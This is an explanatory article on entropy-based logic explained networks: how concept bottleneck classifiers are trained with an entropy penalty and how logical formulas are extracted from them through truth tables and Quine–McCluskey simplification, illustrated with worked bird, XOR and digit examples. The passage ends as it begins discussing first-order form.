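# Entropy-based logic explained networks: reading logical rules from classifiers built on concepts

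## What does it mean to read a rule from a concept-based classifier?

An entropy-based logic explained network is a neural network that classifies inputs and lets a person then read one logical formula for each class. The formulas use properties with ordinary names. In a classifier of bird photographs, for example, one formula is that a bird is a yellow-headed blackbird if and only if its forehead is yellow and its primary colour is black. Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021) introduced the method in *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* and extracted this rule, along with rules for the other species in the same photograph collection.

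An ordinary neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers that training adjusts until the outputs fit a set of labelled examples. An image classifier can have millions of weights, and nobody can look through them and write down the rule they implement. Some researchers therefore build separate tools to explain a network after it has been trained. Barbiero and colleagues instead change the network and its training so that the trained network yields a simple formula, an approach they call explainable by design.

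### From photograph to concepts, from concepts to species

The method needs a classifier that works in two steps. First, a concept encoder g takes the raw input x and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of a fixed list of concepts, such as "has a yellow forehead" or "has a white belly". Then a label head f predicts the class from those scores, so the whole prediction is f(g(x)).

Given the pixel values of a photograph of a yellow-headed blackbird, the encoder g might return 0.97 for a yellow forehead, 0.94 for a black primary colour, 0.03 for a white belly, and a score for each remaining concept. The label head f computes a score for every species from these concept scores alone. Strictly, a rule about the classifier is a rule about f. It relates concept scores to species and does not describe how g got from pixels to "yellow forehead".

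Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) gave this design the name most researchers now use in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. The bottleneck is the list of concept scores. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) defines it by the condition that the predicted class depends on the input only through the predicted concepts. Koh and colleagues tested the design on knee x-rays and on CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Annotators had labeled each photograph for 312 visual attributes, with a good deal of noise. Koh and colleagues kept 112 of these attributes and cleaned the labels by majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, all crows are labeled as having them.

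After this cleaning step, every photograph of a bird species has the same concept labels, so the 200 species correspond to at most 200 patterns of yes/no labels. If the encoder were perfect, the label head would only have to match these patterns to species names.

The bottleneck is useful for more than rules. A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can correct that score and let the label head predict again. But the bottleneck can also reduce accuracy, even before any rule is extracted. On the bird test photographs, the model of Koh and colleagues had an error rate of 24.0% when they trained the encoder and head separately and 19.9% when they trained them together, compared with 17.5% for a standard network with no concept training.

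### Why a ranking of concepts is not enough

Many explanation methods produce a list of scores showing how much each input mattered. Barbiero and colleagues object that such scores leave out how the network combines the inputs, and the objection also holds when the inputs are concepts. Suppose a method reports that two concepts, "yellow forehead" (c₁) and "black primary colour" (c₂), matter equally for some class. At least three different classes fit that report.

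| c₁: yellow forehead | c₂: black primary colour | Both (AND) | At least one (OR) | Exactly one (XOR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first class is the yellow-headed blackbird, and the other two are invented. Swapping c₁ and c₂ leaves all three classes unchanged, so any importance measure that treats the concepts symmetrically must give them the same score. But a brown bird with a yellow forehead belongs to the two invented classes and not the first, which a reader cannot work out from the importance ranking alone.

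Researchers have long used XOR ("exclusive or") to show what simple models cannot do. If the four combinations of c₁ and c₂ are equally common, knowing only one of the concepts leaves the probability that XOR is true at one half. A method that tests one concept at a time would therefore score both as irrelevant, even though together they determine the answer.

It also defeats the simplest label head. For the birds, Koh and colleagues used a single linear layer, which multiplies each concept score by a weight and adds the results. With two concepts and a yes/no class, such a head answers yes when

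w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + b > 0

for some weights w₁ and w₂ and a constant b. To reproduce the XOR column, the numbers would have to meet four conditions, one per row:

- row 0, 0 must give no, so b ≤ 0;
- row 0, 1 must give yes, so w₂ + b > 0;
- row 1, 0 must give yes, so w₁ + b > 0;
- row 1, 1 must give no, so w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0.

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, which means w₁ + w₂ + b > −b. Since b ≤ 0, w₁ + w₂ + b must be positive, and the fourth condition fails. No choice of weights meets all four conditions, so a linear head can get at most three of the four rows right. A network with one hidden layer can get all four. If one hidden unit computes c₁ − c₂ and another computes c₂ − c₁, each replacing negative results with 0, their sum equals the XOR column.

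*Concept Embedding Models* (2022) includes XOR among its test tasks. The input is a pair of random numbers between 0 and 1, the two concepts are whether each number exceeds 0.5, and the label is their XOR. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2025) observes that concept bottleneck models still typically have linear heads and fail on XOR and on tasks that require counting.

The weights of a linear label head are fairly easy to read, since each concept raises or lowers the score by a fixed amount, but there are entire classes of rules that such a head cannot represent. A head with hidden layers can represent those rules, but its weights don't show how the concepts combine. Extracting a formula is an attempt to recover that combination while keeping the hidden layers.

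A linear head can compute any rule that is a single AND. For example, it can compute the yellow-headed blackbird's rule with a weight of 1 on both concepts and b = −1.5. The argument from XOR is therefore weaker for bird species, which have one concept pattern each. The main advantage of a formula there is brevity, because a linear head over 112 concepts can spread small weights across all of them.

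### Truth tables, literals and minterms

The columns of the table above are Boolean functions. A Boolean function takes a fixed number of yes/no values (1 or 0) and returns one yes/no value. Its truth table lists the output for every combination of inputs, so it has 4 rows for two concepts and 2ᵏ rows for k concepts.

Logicians write ∧ for AND, ∨ for OR and ¬ for NOT. A literal is a concept or its negation, so two concepts give four literals: c₁, ¬c₁, c₂ and ¬c₂. A minterm is an AND that contains every concept exactly once, plain or negated. Each minterm is true in exactly one row of the truth table. For example, the minterm c₁ ∧ ¬c₂ is true only for a bird with a yellow forehead whose primary colour is not black.

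That gives a mechanical recipe for turning any truth table into a formula. Find the rows where the output is 1, write the minterm of each, and join the minterms with OR. The XOR column has a 1 in its second and third rows, so the formula is

(¬c₁ ∧ c₂) ∨ (c₁ ∧ ¬c₂).

A formula of this shape, an OR of ANDs of literals, is in disjunctive normal form (DNF). The ANDs do not have to be full minterms. For the OR column, the recipe produces three minterms, (¬c₁ ∧ c₂) ∨ (c₁ ∧ ¬c₂) ∨ (c₁ ∧ c₂), but c₁ ∨ c₂ is also in DNF and means the same. So one Boolean function can have both a long formula and a short one, and a reader will want the short one.

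The same method works on any truth table, including one made by rounding a trained label head's concept scores and outputs to 0 or 1. Barbiero and colleagues describe the resulting formulas as first-order logic because each begins with "for every input" and then states that the class holds if and only if a certain combination of concepts does. That combination uses only AND, OR and NOT.

A truth table over many concepts is too large to read. Barbiero and colleagues kept 108 attributes for the birds, and a full table over 108 concepts has about 3 × 10³² rows, with 108 literals in every minterm. A table over four concepts has only 16 rows, with four literals in each minterm, which a person can read easily. The recipe is therefore useful only if the network relies on few concepts for each class, which it has to learn to do during training.

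### Making a network rely on few concepts

The idea of training a network on concepts and then describing it in logic came from constraint-based learning, in which a network is trained to satisfy stated relations between its outputs. In *A Constraint-Based Approach to Learning and Explanation*, Ciravegna, Giannini and colleagues (2020) had neural networks learn these relations rather than be given them, then wrote the relations as first-order formulas. *Human-Driven FOL Explanations of Deep Learning* (2020), by the same researchers, placed a second network on top of a classifier's outputs, cut its connections until each neuron had only two inputs, and converted each neuron's truth table to DNF. On photographs of objects and their parts, this gave rules such as "bird if and only if beak and not horn". Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues (2021) generalised the approach to a wider family called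 logic explained networks, which includes the entropy-based network.

Cutting connections keeps formulas short, but Barbiero and colleagues judged that it also limits what the network can learn and lowers its accuracy. They wanted a gentler way to encourage the network to use few concepts, and took one from information theory.

Shannon entropy measures how evenly a set of shares is spread. Let the shares α₁, …, αₖ be numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. Their entropy is

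H = −(α₁ ln α₁ + α₂ ln α₂ + … + αₖ ln αₖ),

where ln is the natural logarithm and a share of 0 contributes 0. With four items and an even split, each share is 1/4, and H = −4 × (1/4) × ln(1/4) = ln 4, about 1.39. That is the highest value four items can reach. If one item has the whole share and the other three have none, H = 0, the lowest value possible. Between these extremes, two equal shares of one half give ln 2, about 0.69, and shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 0.94. Raising e to the power H turns the entropy into a rough count of the items in play: 4 for the even split, 2 for the two halves, 1 for the single winner.

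For each class, the first layer of the entropy-based network divides weight among the concepts, and the entropy is computed from these shares. Training aims for correct predictions and low entropy. Entropy falls smoothly as weight gathers on fewer concepts, so the usual training procedure can reduce it together with the prediction error, and nobody has to decide in advance how many connections to keep.

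Barbiero and colleagues wanted a neural label head that is as accurate as an unconstrained one and yields one short formula per class. In their 2021 abstract, they report that the method outperforms white-box models, such as decision trees, whose workings a person can read directly, and that it matches black-box performance. When Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2022) published the paper at AAAI, a large artificial intelligence conference, the abstract still compared the method with white-box models but no longer with black-box ones.

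Whether the method succeeds depends on how much accuracy is lost compared with a network trained without pressure towards simplicity, how faithful the formula is to the network it came from, and how long the formula is. Fidelity measures how often the formula and the network give the same answer, so a formula with low fidelity doesn't describe the network accurately. It is easy to do well on one of these measures by sacrificing another. A shallow decision tree has perfect fidelity because the tree is its own set of rules, but it may classify poorly. For an accurate network, a formula can reproduce the network's answer on every training example by listing all the concept patterns the network accepted, but on a large dataset that formula would be too long to read.

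## How does the entropy layer make each class rely on few concepts?

The entropy layer is the first layer of the label head. Before applying its weights, it scales down each concept score, and the less weight the network places on a concept, the more it scales down that score. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, changes every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and here it adjusts the scaling and the predictions together.

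### From weights to relevance

Take a single class and k concepts. Each concept connects to every unit of the layer, so a whole list of weights leaves concept j. Barbiero and colleagues start by adding up the absolute values of these weights, a sum known as the L1 norm of the list:

γⱼ = |Wⱼ₁| + |Wⱼ₂| + |Wⱼ₃| + …

If the weights leaving a concept are 1.2, −0.8 and 1.0, its norm γ is 3.0. The norm adds absolute values, so a concept that counts against the class can have as large a norm as one that counts for it. This suits the method because its formulas can contain negated concepts. The norm only roughly measures a concept's importance, because a later layer could give little or no weight to a unit with large incoming weights.

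Next, a softmax turns the norms into shares that are all positive and add up to 1:

αⱼ = exp(γⱼ/τ) / (exp(γ₁/τ) + … + exp(γₖ/τ)).

One concept's share can now grow only if others shrink. The researcher chooses the temperature τ, a positive number. When τ is very large, all the shares are nearly equal, and when it is close to 0, the concept with the largest norm has almost the entire total.

With many concepts the shares can be tiny. An even split over the 108 bird attributes gives each a share of 0.009, and multiplying the concept scores by such numbers would almost erase them. The layer therefore divides every share by the largest one, which gives the concept relevance:

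α̃ⱼ = αⱼ / max(α₁, …, αₖ).

The top concept always has relevance 1. The layer multiplies each concept score cⱼ by its relevance and applies an ordinary affine map (weights and constants) to the result:

c̃ⱼ = cⱼ α̃ⱼ, and then h = W c̃ + b.

The same weights W determine how relevant a concept is and multiply its scaled score before the result passes to the rest of the network.

Suppose the head for the yellow-headed blackbird has only four concepts, with invented norms of 3.0, 2.8, 1.5 and 0.5. The table gives each concept's relevance at two temperatures. It also gives the product of norm and relevance at the lower temperature, which shows how strongly each concept still acts on the layer's output.

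| Concept | Norm γ | Relevance at τ = 0.7 | Norm × relevance at τ = 0.7 | Relevance at τ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow forehead | 3.0 | 1 | 3.0 | 1 |
| Black primary colour | 2.8 | 0.75 | 2.1 | 0.96 |
| White belly | 1.5 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Hooked bill | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.61 |

If a photograph scores 0.97 for the forehead and 0.94 for the primary colour, the layer at τ = 0.7 passes on 0.97 and 0.71. It would reduce even a score of 0.9 for a white belly to 0.11.

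The formula for the class may use only concepts with a relevance of at least 0.5. In the example, two concepts meet this threshold at τ = 0.7, and all four meet it at τ = 5.

The cut applies only to the formula, and the network still receives scaled-down scores for the omitted concepts. At τ = 0.7 this hardly matters for the white belly. But if the norm for black primary colour were 2.4 instead of 2.8, its relevance would be 0.42 and the formula would omit it, although it would still affect the layer about a third as strongly as the yellow forehead. The formula and the network rely on the same concepts only if training pushes relevances well away from 0.5.

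### Why each class has its own head

For a problem with several classes, Barbiero and colleagues give each class its own copy of the layer, which they call a head. Each head has its own weights, norms and relevances, but all classes can share the later hidden layers.

If all classes shared one copy of the layer, each concept would have a single relevance for the whole problem. Suppose identifying the blackbird depends on its forehead and primary colour, while identifying a second species depends on its belly and bill. A shared layer would have to keep all four concepts, so both formulas would use four although each needs only two. With 200 species, the layer would have to keep nearly every attribute that distinguishes any of them.

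A related network, the μ network, has the same difficulty because it selects one set of concepts for all its outputs. In *Logic Explained Networks*, Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues (2021) regard this as a severe limitation when there are many classes, and they avoid it by training a separate small network for each class. The entropy layer selects concepts separately for each class within one model.

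Giving each class its own head makes the first layer larger. On the bird photographs, Barbiero and colleagues used 108 concepts and ten hidden neurons per head. With 200 species, the first layer has 108 × 10 × 200 = 216,000 weights, ten times as many as a plain linear head.

### Which concepts survive the cut?

The rule for surviving the cut has a simpler form, which is a derivation from the layer's equations and not a result that Barbiero and colleagues report. Dividing one softmax share by another cancels the sum underneath, so

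α̃ⱼ = exp(γⱼ/τ) / exp(γ_max/τ) = exp(−(γ_max − γⱼ)/τ),

where γ_max is the largest norm for the class. This is at least 1/2 exactly when

γ_max − γⱼ ≤ τ ln 2.

A concept is kept if its norm is within τ ln 2, or about 0.69τ, of the largest. That limit is 0.49 at τ = 0.7 and 3.47 at τ = 5. The four norms in the example span only 2.5, so all four concepts are kept at τ = 5.

The condition compares each concept only with the top one, so the layer sets no upper limit on how many concepts a formula can use. If all 108 norms lie within the permitted gap, the layer keeps all 108 concepts.

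It can also let concepts with no effect on the prediction survive at high temperatures. A norm can't be negative, so no gap can exceed γ_max. If γ_max is below τ ln 2, every concept survives, including one whose weights are all zero. In the example at τ = 5, such a concept would have a relevance of exp(−3.0/5), or 0.55, and could appear in the formula. The μ network avoids this by dividing each norm by the largest and dropping concepts whose ratio is below 0.5, which always removes concepts whose weights are all zero.

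A temperature of 5 doesn't necessarily let many concepts survive, however, because the shares depend only on γ/τ. Doubling every norm has the same effect on the shares as halving the temperature. The number of concepts that survive at a given τ therefore depends on how far apart the norms are, and the entropy penalty pushes them apart during training.

### The loss and the size of λ

For a problem with r classes, Barbiero and colleagues train the network to minimise

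L(f, y) + λ (H(α¹) + … + H(αʳ)),

where αⁱ is the list of shares for class i and H is its entropy. They used cross-entropy for L, the prediction error. Despite its name, it measures something different from the entropy of the shares: it is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. A confident correct answer with p = 0.9 costs 0.11, and p = 0.1 costs 2.30. The coefficient λ sets how much the network should give up in prediction error for a more concentrated set of concepts.

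A very small λ can be enough to remove redundant concepts. *PyTorch, Explain!* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2021) presents a software library for the method and demonstrates it on XOR of two concepts, with λ = 0.00001. An even split between two concepts has an entropy of 0.69, so dropping one concept in both heads would lower the entropy penalty by about 0.000014. But the network could then only guess, which would give a cross-entropy of 0.69. Keeping both concepts therefore gives a much lower total loss, and the formula extracted in the example is XOR. Removing a redundant concept doesn't increase prediction error, so even a tiny penalty can lead the network to drop it if training lasts long enough.

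Barbiero and colleagues chose τ and λ separately for each of their four datasets. They tried combinations on held-out data and looked for ones where both the network and its formulas, used as a classifier, were accurate, so the settings already favour formulas that classify well. The last column of the table gives the permitted gap that follows from each temperature.

| Task | Concepts | τ | λ | Permitted gap, τ ln 2 |
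|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-II: does an intensive-care patient recover? | 90 | 0.7 | 0.001 | 0.49 |
| V-Dem: is a country an electoral democracy? | 82 | 5 | 0.00001 | 3.47 |
| MNIST: is a handwritten digit even or odd? | 10 | 5 | 0.0000001 | 3.47 |
| CUB: which species is the bird? | 108 | 0.7 | 0.0001 | 0.49 |

The settings differ widely. λ varies by a factor of 10,000, and PyTorch, Explain!'s *Logic layers* gives yet another temperature, 0.6, as the library's default. On V-Dem, changes within a narrower range (τ from 4 to 6, λ from 0.000001 to 0.001) had only minor effects.

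The digit task shows how weak the selection can be. Each image contains exactly one digit, so a network could recognise even numbers from the five even digits alone. Yet the formula that Barbiero and colleagues extracted for "even" mentions all ten digits in every AND clause. With λ at one ten-millionth, concentrating all the attention on a single concept would lower the loss by at most 0.00000023 per class, and the high temperature lets concepts with quite different norms pass the cutoff. On V-Dem, at the same temperature, a formula for non-electoral democracies mentions only five of the 82 concepts, although simplification during extraction may partly explain this.

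The layer can also be used without the penalty. *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts* (2022), which explains networks that classify graphs, keeps the layer but removes the penalty because each of its inputs already has a single active concept.

### Which way does the penalty push each concept?

A second derivation shows what the entropy penalty does to each norm. Raising γⱼ slightly raises its own share at the rate αⱼ(1 − αⱼ)/τ and lowers every other share αₗ at the rate αⱼαₗ/τ. The entropy is a sum of terms −αₗ ln αₗ, and each term changes with its share at the rate −(ln αₗ + 1). Multiplying the rates and adding them up, the terms from the "+ 1" cancel because the shares always total 1. What remains is

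∂H/∂γⱼ = −(αⱼ/τ)(ln αⱼ + H).

Gradient descent moves in the opposite direction, so the penalty raises γⱼ when ln αⱼ + H is positive, which means when

αⱼ > e^(−H).

e^H is roughly the number of concepts the class relies on, so e^(−H) is the share each would have if that many concepts split the total evenly. Concepts with a larger share than this gain weight, and those with a smaller share lose weight.

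In the blackbird example at τ = 0.7, the shares are 0.527, 0.396, 0.062 and 0.015. The entropy is 0.94, so the effective number of concepts is about 2.6 and the dividing line is 0.391. Before multiplication by λ, the pushes on the four norms are +0.225, +0.007, −0.163 and −0.069. They sum to zero because adding the same amount to every norm would leave the shares unchanged, so the penalty moves weight between concepts without reducing the total. The white belly is pushed down harder than the hooked bill because the factor αⱼ shrinks the push on concepts that are already negligible.

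The black primary colour is only just above the line. If each of the four norms moves by a tenth of its push, the gap between the first two concepts grows from 0.20 to 0.22, and the second concept falls below the line. From then on the penalty pushes it down too. If the penalty acted alone, the class would end up with a single concept. The penalty would not push two concepts with exactly equal shares, but any difference between them would grow.

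The entropy penalty does not depend on how many concepts a class needs. If a class needs two, only the prediction error can keep the second, and it does so when losing that concept would make the network's predictions worse. A λ that is too large can therefore do harm, because the network would then drop concepts it needs.

A higher temperature weakens the push. At τ = 5, the same norms give shares between 0.18 and 0.30, the effective number of concepts is about 3.9, and the push on the yellow forehead falls from 0.225 to 0.010. Raising τ therefore makes concepts more likely to survive the cut, both because the cut permits a wider gap between norms and because the weaker push widens gaps more slowly.

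### Would a simpler penalty do as well?

A more common way to make a network use few inputs is an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute values of the weights to the loss. For the first layer, the penalty is λ(γ₁ + … + γₖ). The μ network uses an L1 penalty. Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that it could have a similar effect to entropy, but argue that it penalises concepts unrelated to the class too weakly, while entropy shrinks the relevance of these concepts to zero and keeps that of the others close to one.

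The equations give some reason to expect a difference. The L1 penalty grows by the same amount when any γⱼ grows by one unit, so under plain gradient descent it lowers all the norms at the same rate until a weight reaches zero. Until then, the gaps between the norms stay the same, and so do the relevances. Once an unneeded concept's norm reaches zero, it can't fall further, so if the other norms keep falling, the gap narrows and that concept's relevance rises. Under an L1 penalty, only the prediction error can widen the gaps, whereas the entropy penalty widens them directly.

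Barbiero and colleagues tested the two penalties on a small invented dataset with four yes/no features, x₁ to x₄, and two classes with their complements. The class y is the XOR of x₁ and x₂, and z is the OR of x₃ and x₄ (the printed formula for z has an AND sign, but the text and the data have OR). The first four of the eight rows cover the four combinations of x₁ and x₂ with x₃ and x₄ at 0, and the last four cover the combinations of x₃ and x₄ with x₁ and x₂ at 0.

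They trained three networks on these rows, each with hidden layers of 20 and 10 units, for 18,000 passes through the data:

- Model A had an ordinary first layer and an L1 penalty. Training removed some connections, but the remaining weights did not make it clear which features mattered for which class.
- Model B had the entropy layer and an L1 penalty. It gave a relevance for every feature and class, but x₃ kept a relevance of about 0.99 for y, although y is defined by x₁ and x₂ alone.
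- Model C had the entropy layer and the entropy penalty. It discarded the redundant features, and its formulas matched the definitions of the classes.

The comparison between A and B supports the layer, since separate heads give a relevance for each class and a common weight matrix does not. The comparison between B and C is meant to support the penalty, but the data complicate the result.

In these eight rows, x₃ is related to y. Whenever x₃ is 1, y is 0, and when x₃ is 0, y is 1 in two rows out of six. The correlation between x₃ and y is −1/3, as strong as the +1/3 correlation between x₁ and y. No row combines x₃ = 1 with exactly one of x₁ and x₂, so "XOR of x₁ and x₂" and "XOR of x₁ and x₂, and not x₃" fit every row equally well. Model B may have learned something closer to the second rule. Model C found the first, which uses fewer features, as the entropy penalty is meant to encourage.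 This result shows a preference among redundant features, but it is not evidence about how the penalty affects features unrelated to the class.

The two penalties are also difficult to compare because they can differ in strength even with the same coefficient, and Barbiero and colleagues set λ = 0.0001 for both. The entropy of four shares cannot exceed 1.39, while a sum of absolute weights has no upper limit and is 7.8 for the four norms in the blackbird example. In that example, before multiplication by λ, L1 would push every norm down by 1, while the largest push from entropy is 0.225. It is therefore hard to tell which model was under more pressure to simplify. A stronger L1 penalty might have removed x₃, and a fair comparison would vary both coefficients and compare networks of similar accuracy.

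Barbiero and colleagues give a temperature only for model C, 0.3. A different temperature for model B is unlikely to explain the result by itself. Even if model B's temperature were 5, recomputing its relevances from the same weights at 0.3 would lower x₃'s relevance only from 0.99 to about 0.85, well above the cutoff. At τ = 0.3, a relevance of 0.99 would mean that the norm of x₃'s weights was within 0.003 of the largest norm. The relevances alone don't show whether L1 left x₃ weighted about as heavily as the features that define y or shrank all the norms close to zero.

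The test also does not cover L1 as the μ network uses it. Ciravegna and colleagues remove the weaker concepts halfway through training, by the ratio of their norms, and then let the network adjust to their absence. Model B has neither this pruning rule nor the adjustment afterward. Its failure is good evidence that the entropy layer's cut, which depends on differences between norms, works poorly with a penalty that does not widen those differences. Testing whether entropy selects concepts better than a well-tuned L1 network with its own pruning rule would require larger datasets and several training runs.

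## How does the trained network become a logical formula?

Training produces a network and, for each class, a relevance for every concept. To get a formula from these without changing the network, Barbiero and colleagues run a set of samples through it, round the scores to 0 or 1, and apply the truth-table recipe to the result.

### The extraction step by step

For one class, the procedure is as follows.

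1. Round each sample's concept scores, so that a score of at least 0.5 becomes 1 and a lower score becomes 0.
2. Delete the concepts whose relevance for this class is below 0.5.
3. Run the original, unrounded scores through the network and round its output for the class at 0.5.
4. Write one row per sample, with the remaining concepts first and the rounded output last. These rows are the empirical truth table.
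5. Turn each pattern that has a row with output 1 into a minterm.
6. Count the samples that match each minterm, a number called its support, and sort the minterms from most to least support.
7. Go down the list and join minterms with OR while each addition makes the formula more accurate on a validation set, which is a set of samples kept apart from the training data.
8. Simplify the result, for example with the Quine–McCluskey algorithm.

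Each minterm from step 5 explains individual predictions by giving the values of the concepts the network mainly relied on when it put a photograph in the class. The class formula joins such explanations.

Accounts of steps 6 and 7 differ. In *Explainable Malware Detection with Tailored Logic Explained Networks*, Anthony, Giannini and colleagues (2024) describe a standard version that ranks minterms by how accurately each one classifies by itself. It considers only the best k, so the work grows roughly with n × k for n candidate minterms. They also describe a "raw" version that joins the k most frequent minterms with no accuracy check, and later work merges minterms in other ways. The stopping rule is also ambiguous. Barbiero and colleagues' wording suggests stopping at the first minterm that brings no improvement, while Anthony and colleagues describe skipping that minterm and continuing.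 Stopping at a common but bad minterm would lose every good minterm further down the list.

Step 7 measures accuracy against the true labels, not the network's predictions, so it can drop a pattern that the network accepts but is usually wrong about. The formula then classifies more accurately but describes the network less faithfully.

### XOR with two irrelevant concepts

This example reuses the invented class of birds that have either a yellow forehead (c₁) or a black primary colour (c₂), but not both. It adds two concepts unrelated to the class, a white belly (c₃) and a hooked bill (c₄). Suppose the trained head gives the four concepts relevances of 1, 0.94, 0.08 and 0.03, and eight photographs produce the invented scores below.

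| Photograph | c₁ | c₂ | c₃ | c₄ | Network output | Row: c₁, c₂ → output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.96 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.91 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| 6 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0, 0 → 0 |
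| 7 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 1, 1 → 0 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 1, 1 → 0 |

Only c₁ and c₂ have a relevance of at least 0.5, so the last column leaves out the belly and the bill. The rows with output 1 give two minterms, ¬c₁ ∧ c₂ with a support of 3 and c₁ ∧ ¬c₂ with a support of 2.

Now take a validation set of eight other photographs, two for each combination of c₁ and c₂. A formula with no minterms always answers no, which is right for four of the eight. Adding ¬c₁ ∧ c₂ raises that to six, and adding c₁ ∧ ¬c₂ raises it to eight. The two minterms have nothing in common that could be simplified, so the final formula is

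(¬c₁ ∧ c₂) ∨ (c₁ ∧ ¬c₂),

which is XOR, in four literals.

Without step 2, the recipe would give five minterms of four literals each, because the five accepted photographs have five different patterns over all four concepts. Even the shortest equivalent formula has nine literals. Three of these concern the belly or the bill, and they appear only because these few photographs happen not to include the other combinations.

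In a tutorial for their software library, Barbiero and colleagues add 100 irrelevant features to XOR. The library returns the same formula and reports 100% accuracy and a complexity of 4. But the added features are 0 in every sample, so they can't create new patterns or match the class by chance. Irrelevant concepts in real data vary from sample to sample, which makes selection harder than in this example.

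### How Quine–McCluskey shortens a formula

The Quine–McCluskey algorithm simplifies a formula by merging two ANDs that are identical except that one contains a concept and the other its negation. That concept makes no difference, so the part they share can replace both. Barbiero and colleagues give the example (person ∧ nose) ∨ (¬person ∧ nose), which simplifies to "nose".

The algorithm merges pairs of this kind until no pair is left to merge. It then picks the smallest set of the remaining terms that still covers every original minterm. One of the formulas that Barbiero and colleagues extracted from intensive-care records shows how much this can save. Let m stand for a malignancy, a for high age and v for a normal amount of intravenous fluid on the first day. The formula for patients who do not recover is

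m ∨ (a ∧ ¬v).

This formula has five minterms, one for each of the patterns (m, a, v) = 100, 101, 110, 111 and 010. The first two differ only in v, so they merge into 10–, where the dash means that the value doesn't matter. Likewise, 110 and 111 merge into 11–. These two results differ only in a, so they merge into 1––, which is m. The last pattern, 010, merges with 110 into –10, which is a ∧ ¬v. The terms m and a ∧ ¬v cover all five patterns, which reduces the formula from 15 literals to three.

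The simplified formula is true for exactly the same patterns as the original, so simplifying it this way does not reduce accuracy. But the computation required can grow exponentially with the number of concepts, which is another reason to keep few of them.

### Gaps and contradictions in the table

Because the empirical truth table has one row per sample, it can repeat some patterns and lack others.

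A pattern missing from the data gets no minterm, so the formula is false for it, whatever the network would predict. Without photographs 4 and 5, the formula for the XOR class would have been ¬c₁ ∧ c₂. It would then be false for every bird with a yellow forehead and a different primary colour, although the network assigns such birds to the class.

In the handwritten-digit task, ten concepts have 1,024 possible patterns, but each image shows one digit, so a perfect encoder would produce only ten of them and the rest of the truth table would be missing. The formula for "even" has one minterm for each even digit and is false for all other patterns. Barbiero and colleagues give the correct rule as zero ⊕ two ⊕ four ⊕ six ⊕ eight, where ⊕ means XOR, and report that their formula matches it. The two agree on the ten patterns that occur, but a chain of XORs is true whenever an odd number of its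 parts are true. If the encoder scored a messy image as zero, two and four at once, the XOR rule would classify it as even and the extracted formula would not.

The missing patterns also keep this formula long. Any two of its five minterms differ in two concepts, so Quine–McCluskey cannot merge any of them and the formula keeps 50 literals. Engineers who use the algorithm to design circuits often mark impossible input patterns as "don't care", so the algorithm can treat each as true or false, whichever gives the shorter formula. That option would shorten the formula to "zero or two or four or six or eight". The shorter formula would also give answers for patterns on which nobody had checked the network.

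Another problem is that rounding can give samples with different scores the same pattern. Barbiero and colleagues point out that the score pairs (0.1, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.9) both become (0, 1). This is harmless if the network gives both samples the same output, but the outputs can differ. Suppose a network outputs 1 when the two scores add up to more than 0.95, and 0 otherwise. The first pair adds up to 0.8 and the second to 1.1, so the table contains the pattern (0, 1) once with output 0 and once with output 1.

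Barbiero and colleagues suggest avoiding such collisions by splitting a concept into finer ones. They do something similar with the intensive-care records, where they turn age and other measurements into categories such as low, normal and high. Splitting is harder with an image encoder's scores, because they reflect how strongly the encoder detects a concept. No obvious named property separates a score of 0.7 for a black primary colour from a score of 0.9.

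Deleting concepts can also produce contradictions, because the network still uses their scaled-down scores. Suppose the primary colour in the XOR example had a relevance of only 0.42 and the network still classified every photograph correctly. The table would then contain only c₁. Photographs 1, 2, 3 and 6 would all have the pattern 0, with output 1 for three of them and 0 for the fourth. Photographs 4, 5, 7 and 8 would have the pattern 1, with output 1 for two of them and 0 for the other two. The minterms would be ¬c₁ and c₁. Each is right for four of the eight validation photographs, no better than a formula with no minterms, so step 7 would keep neither, and the network would yield no usable formula despite being accurate.

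Step 5 writes a minterm if the network accepted at least one sample with that pattern, even if it rejected 99 others. The validation step has to remove such minterms. If accuracy is the share of correct answers, a minterm improves it only when more than half of the validation samples with that pattern belong to the class according to their true labels. For a rare pattern, that majority may be based on only a few samples.

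*Digital Histopathology with Graph Neural Networks* (2023), which applies logic explained networks to tissue images, describes a variant that feeds the network rounded concepts instead of scores. Samples with the same rounded values for all concepts then always get the same output, so rounding can't cause contradictions, though deleting concepts still can. But the table then describes how the network responds to scores of exactly 0 and 1, which a real encoder rarely produces.

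### Is the formula really first-order?

Written out in full, the rule for the yellow-headed blackbird is

∀x: YellowHeadedBlackbird(x) ↔ YellowForehead(x) ∧ BlackPrimaryColour(x).

The symbol ∀x means "for every x", and ↔ means "if and only if". YellowForehead is a predicate, a property that is true or false of whatever is in the brackets.

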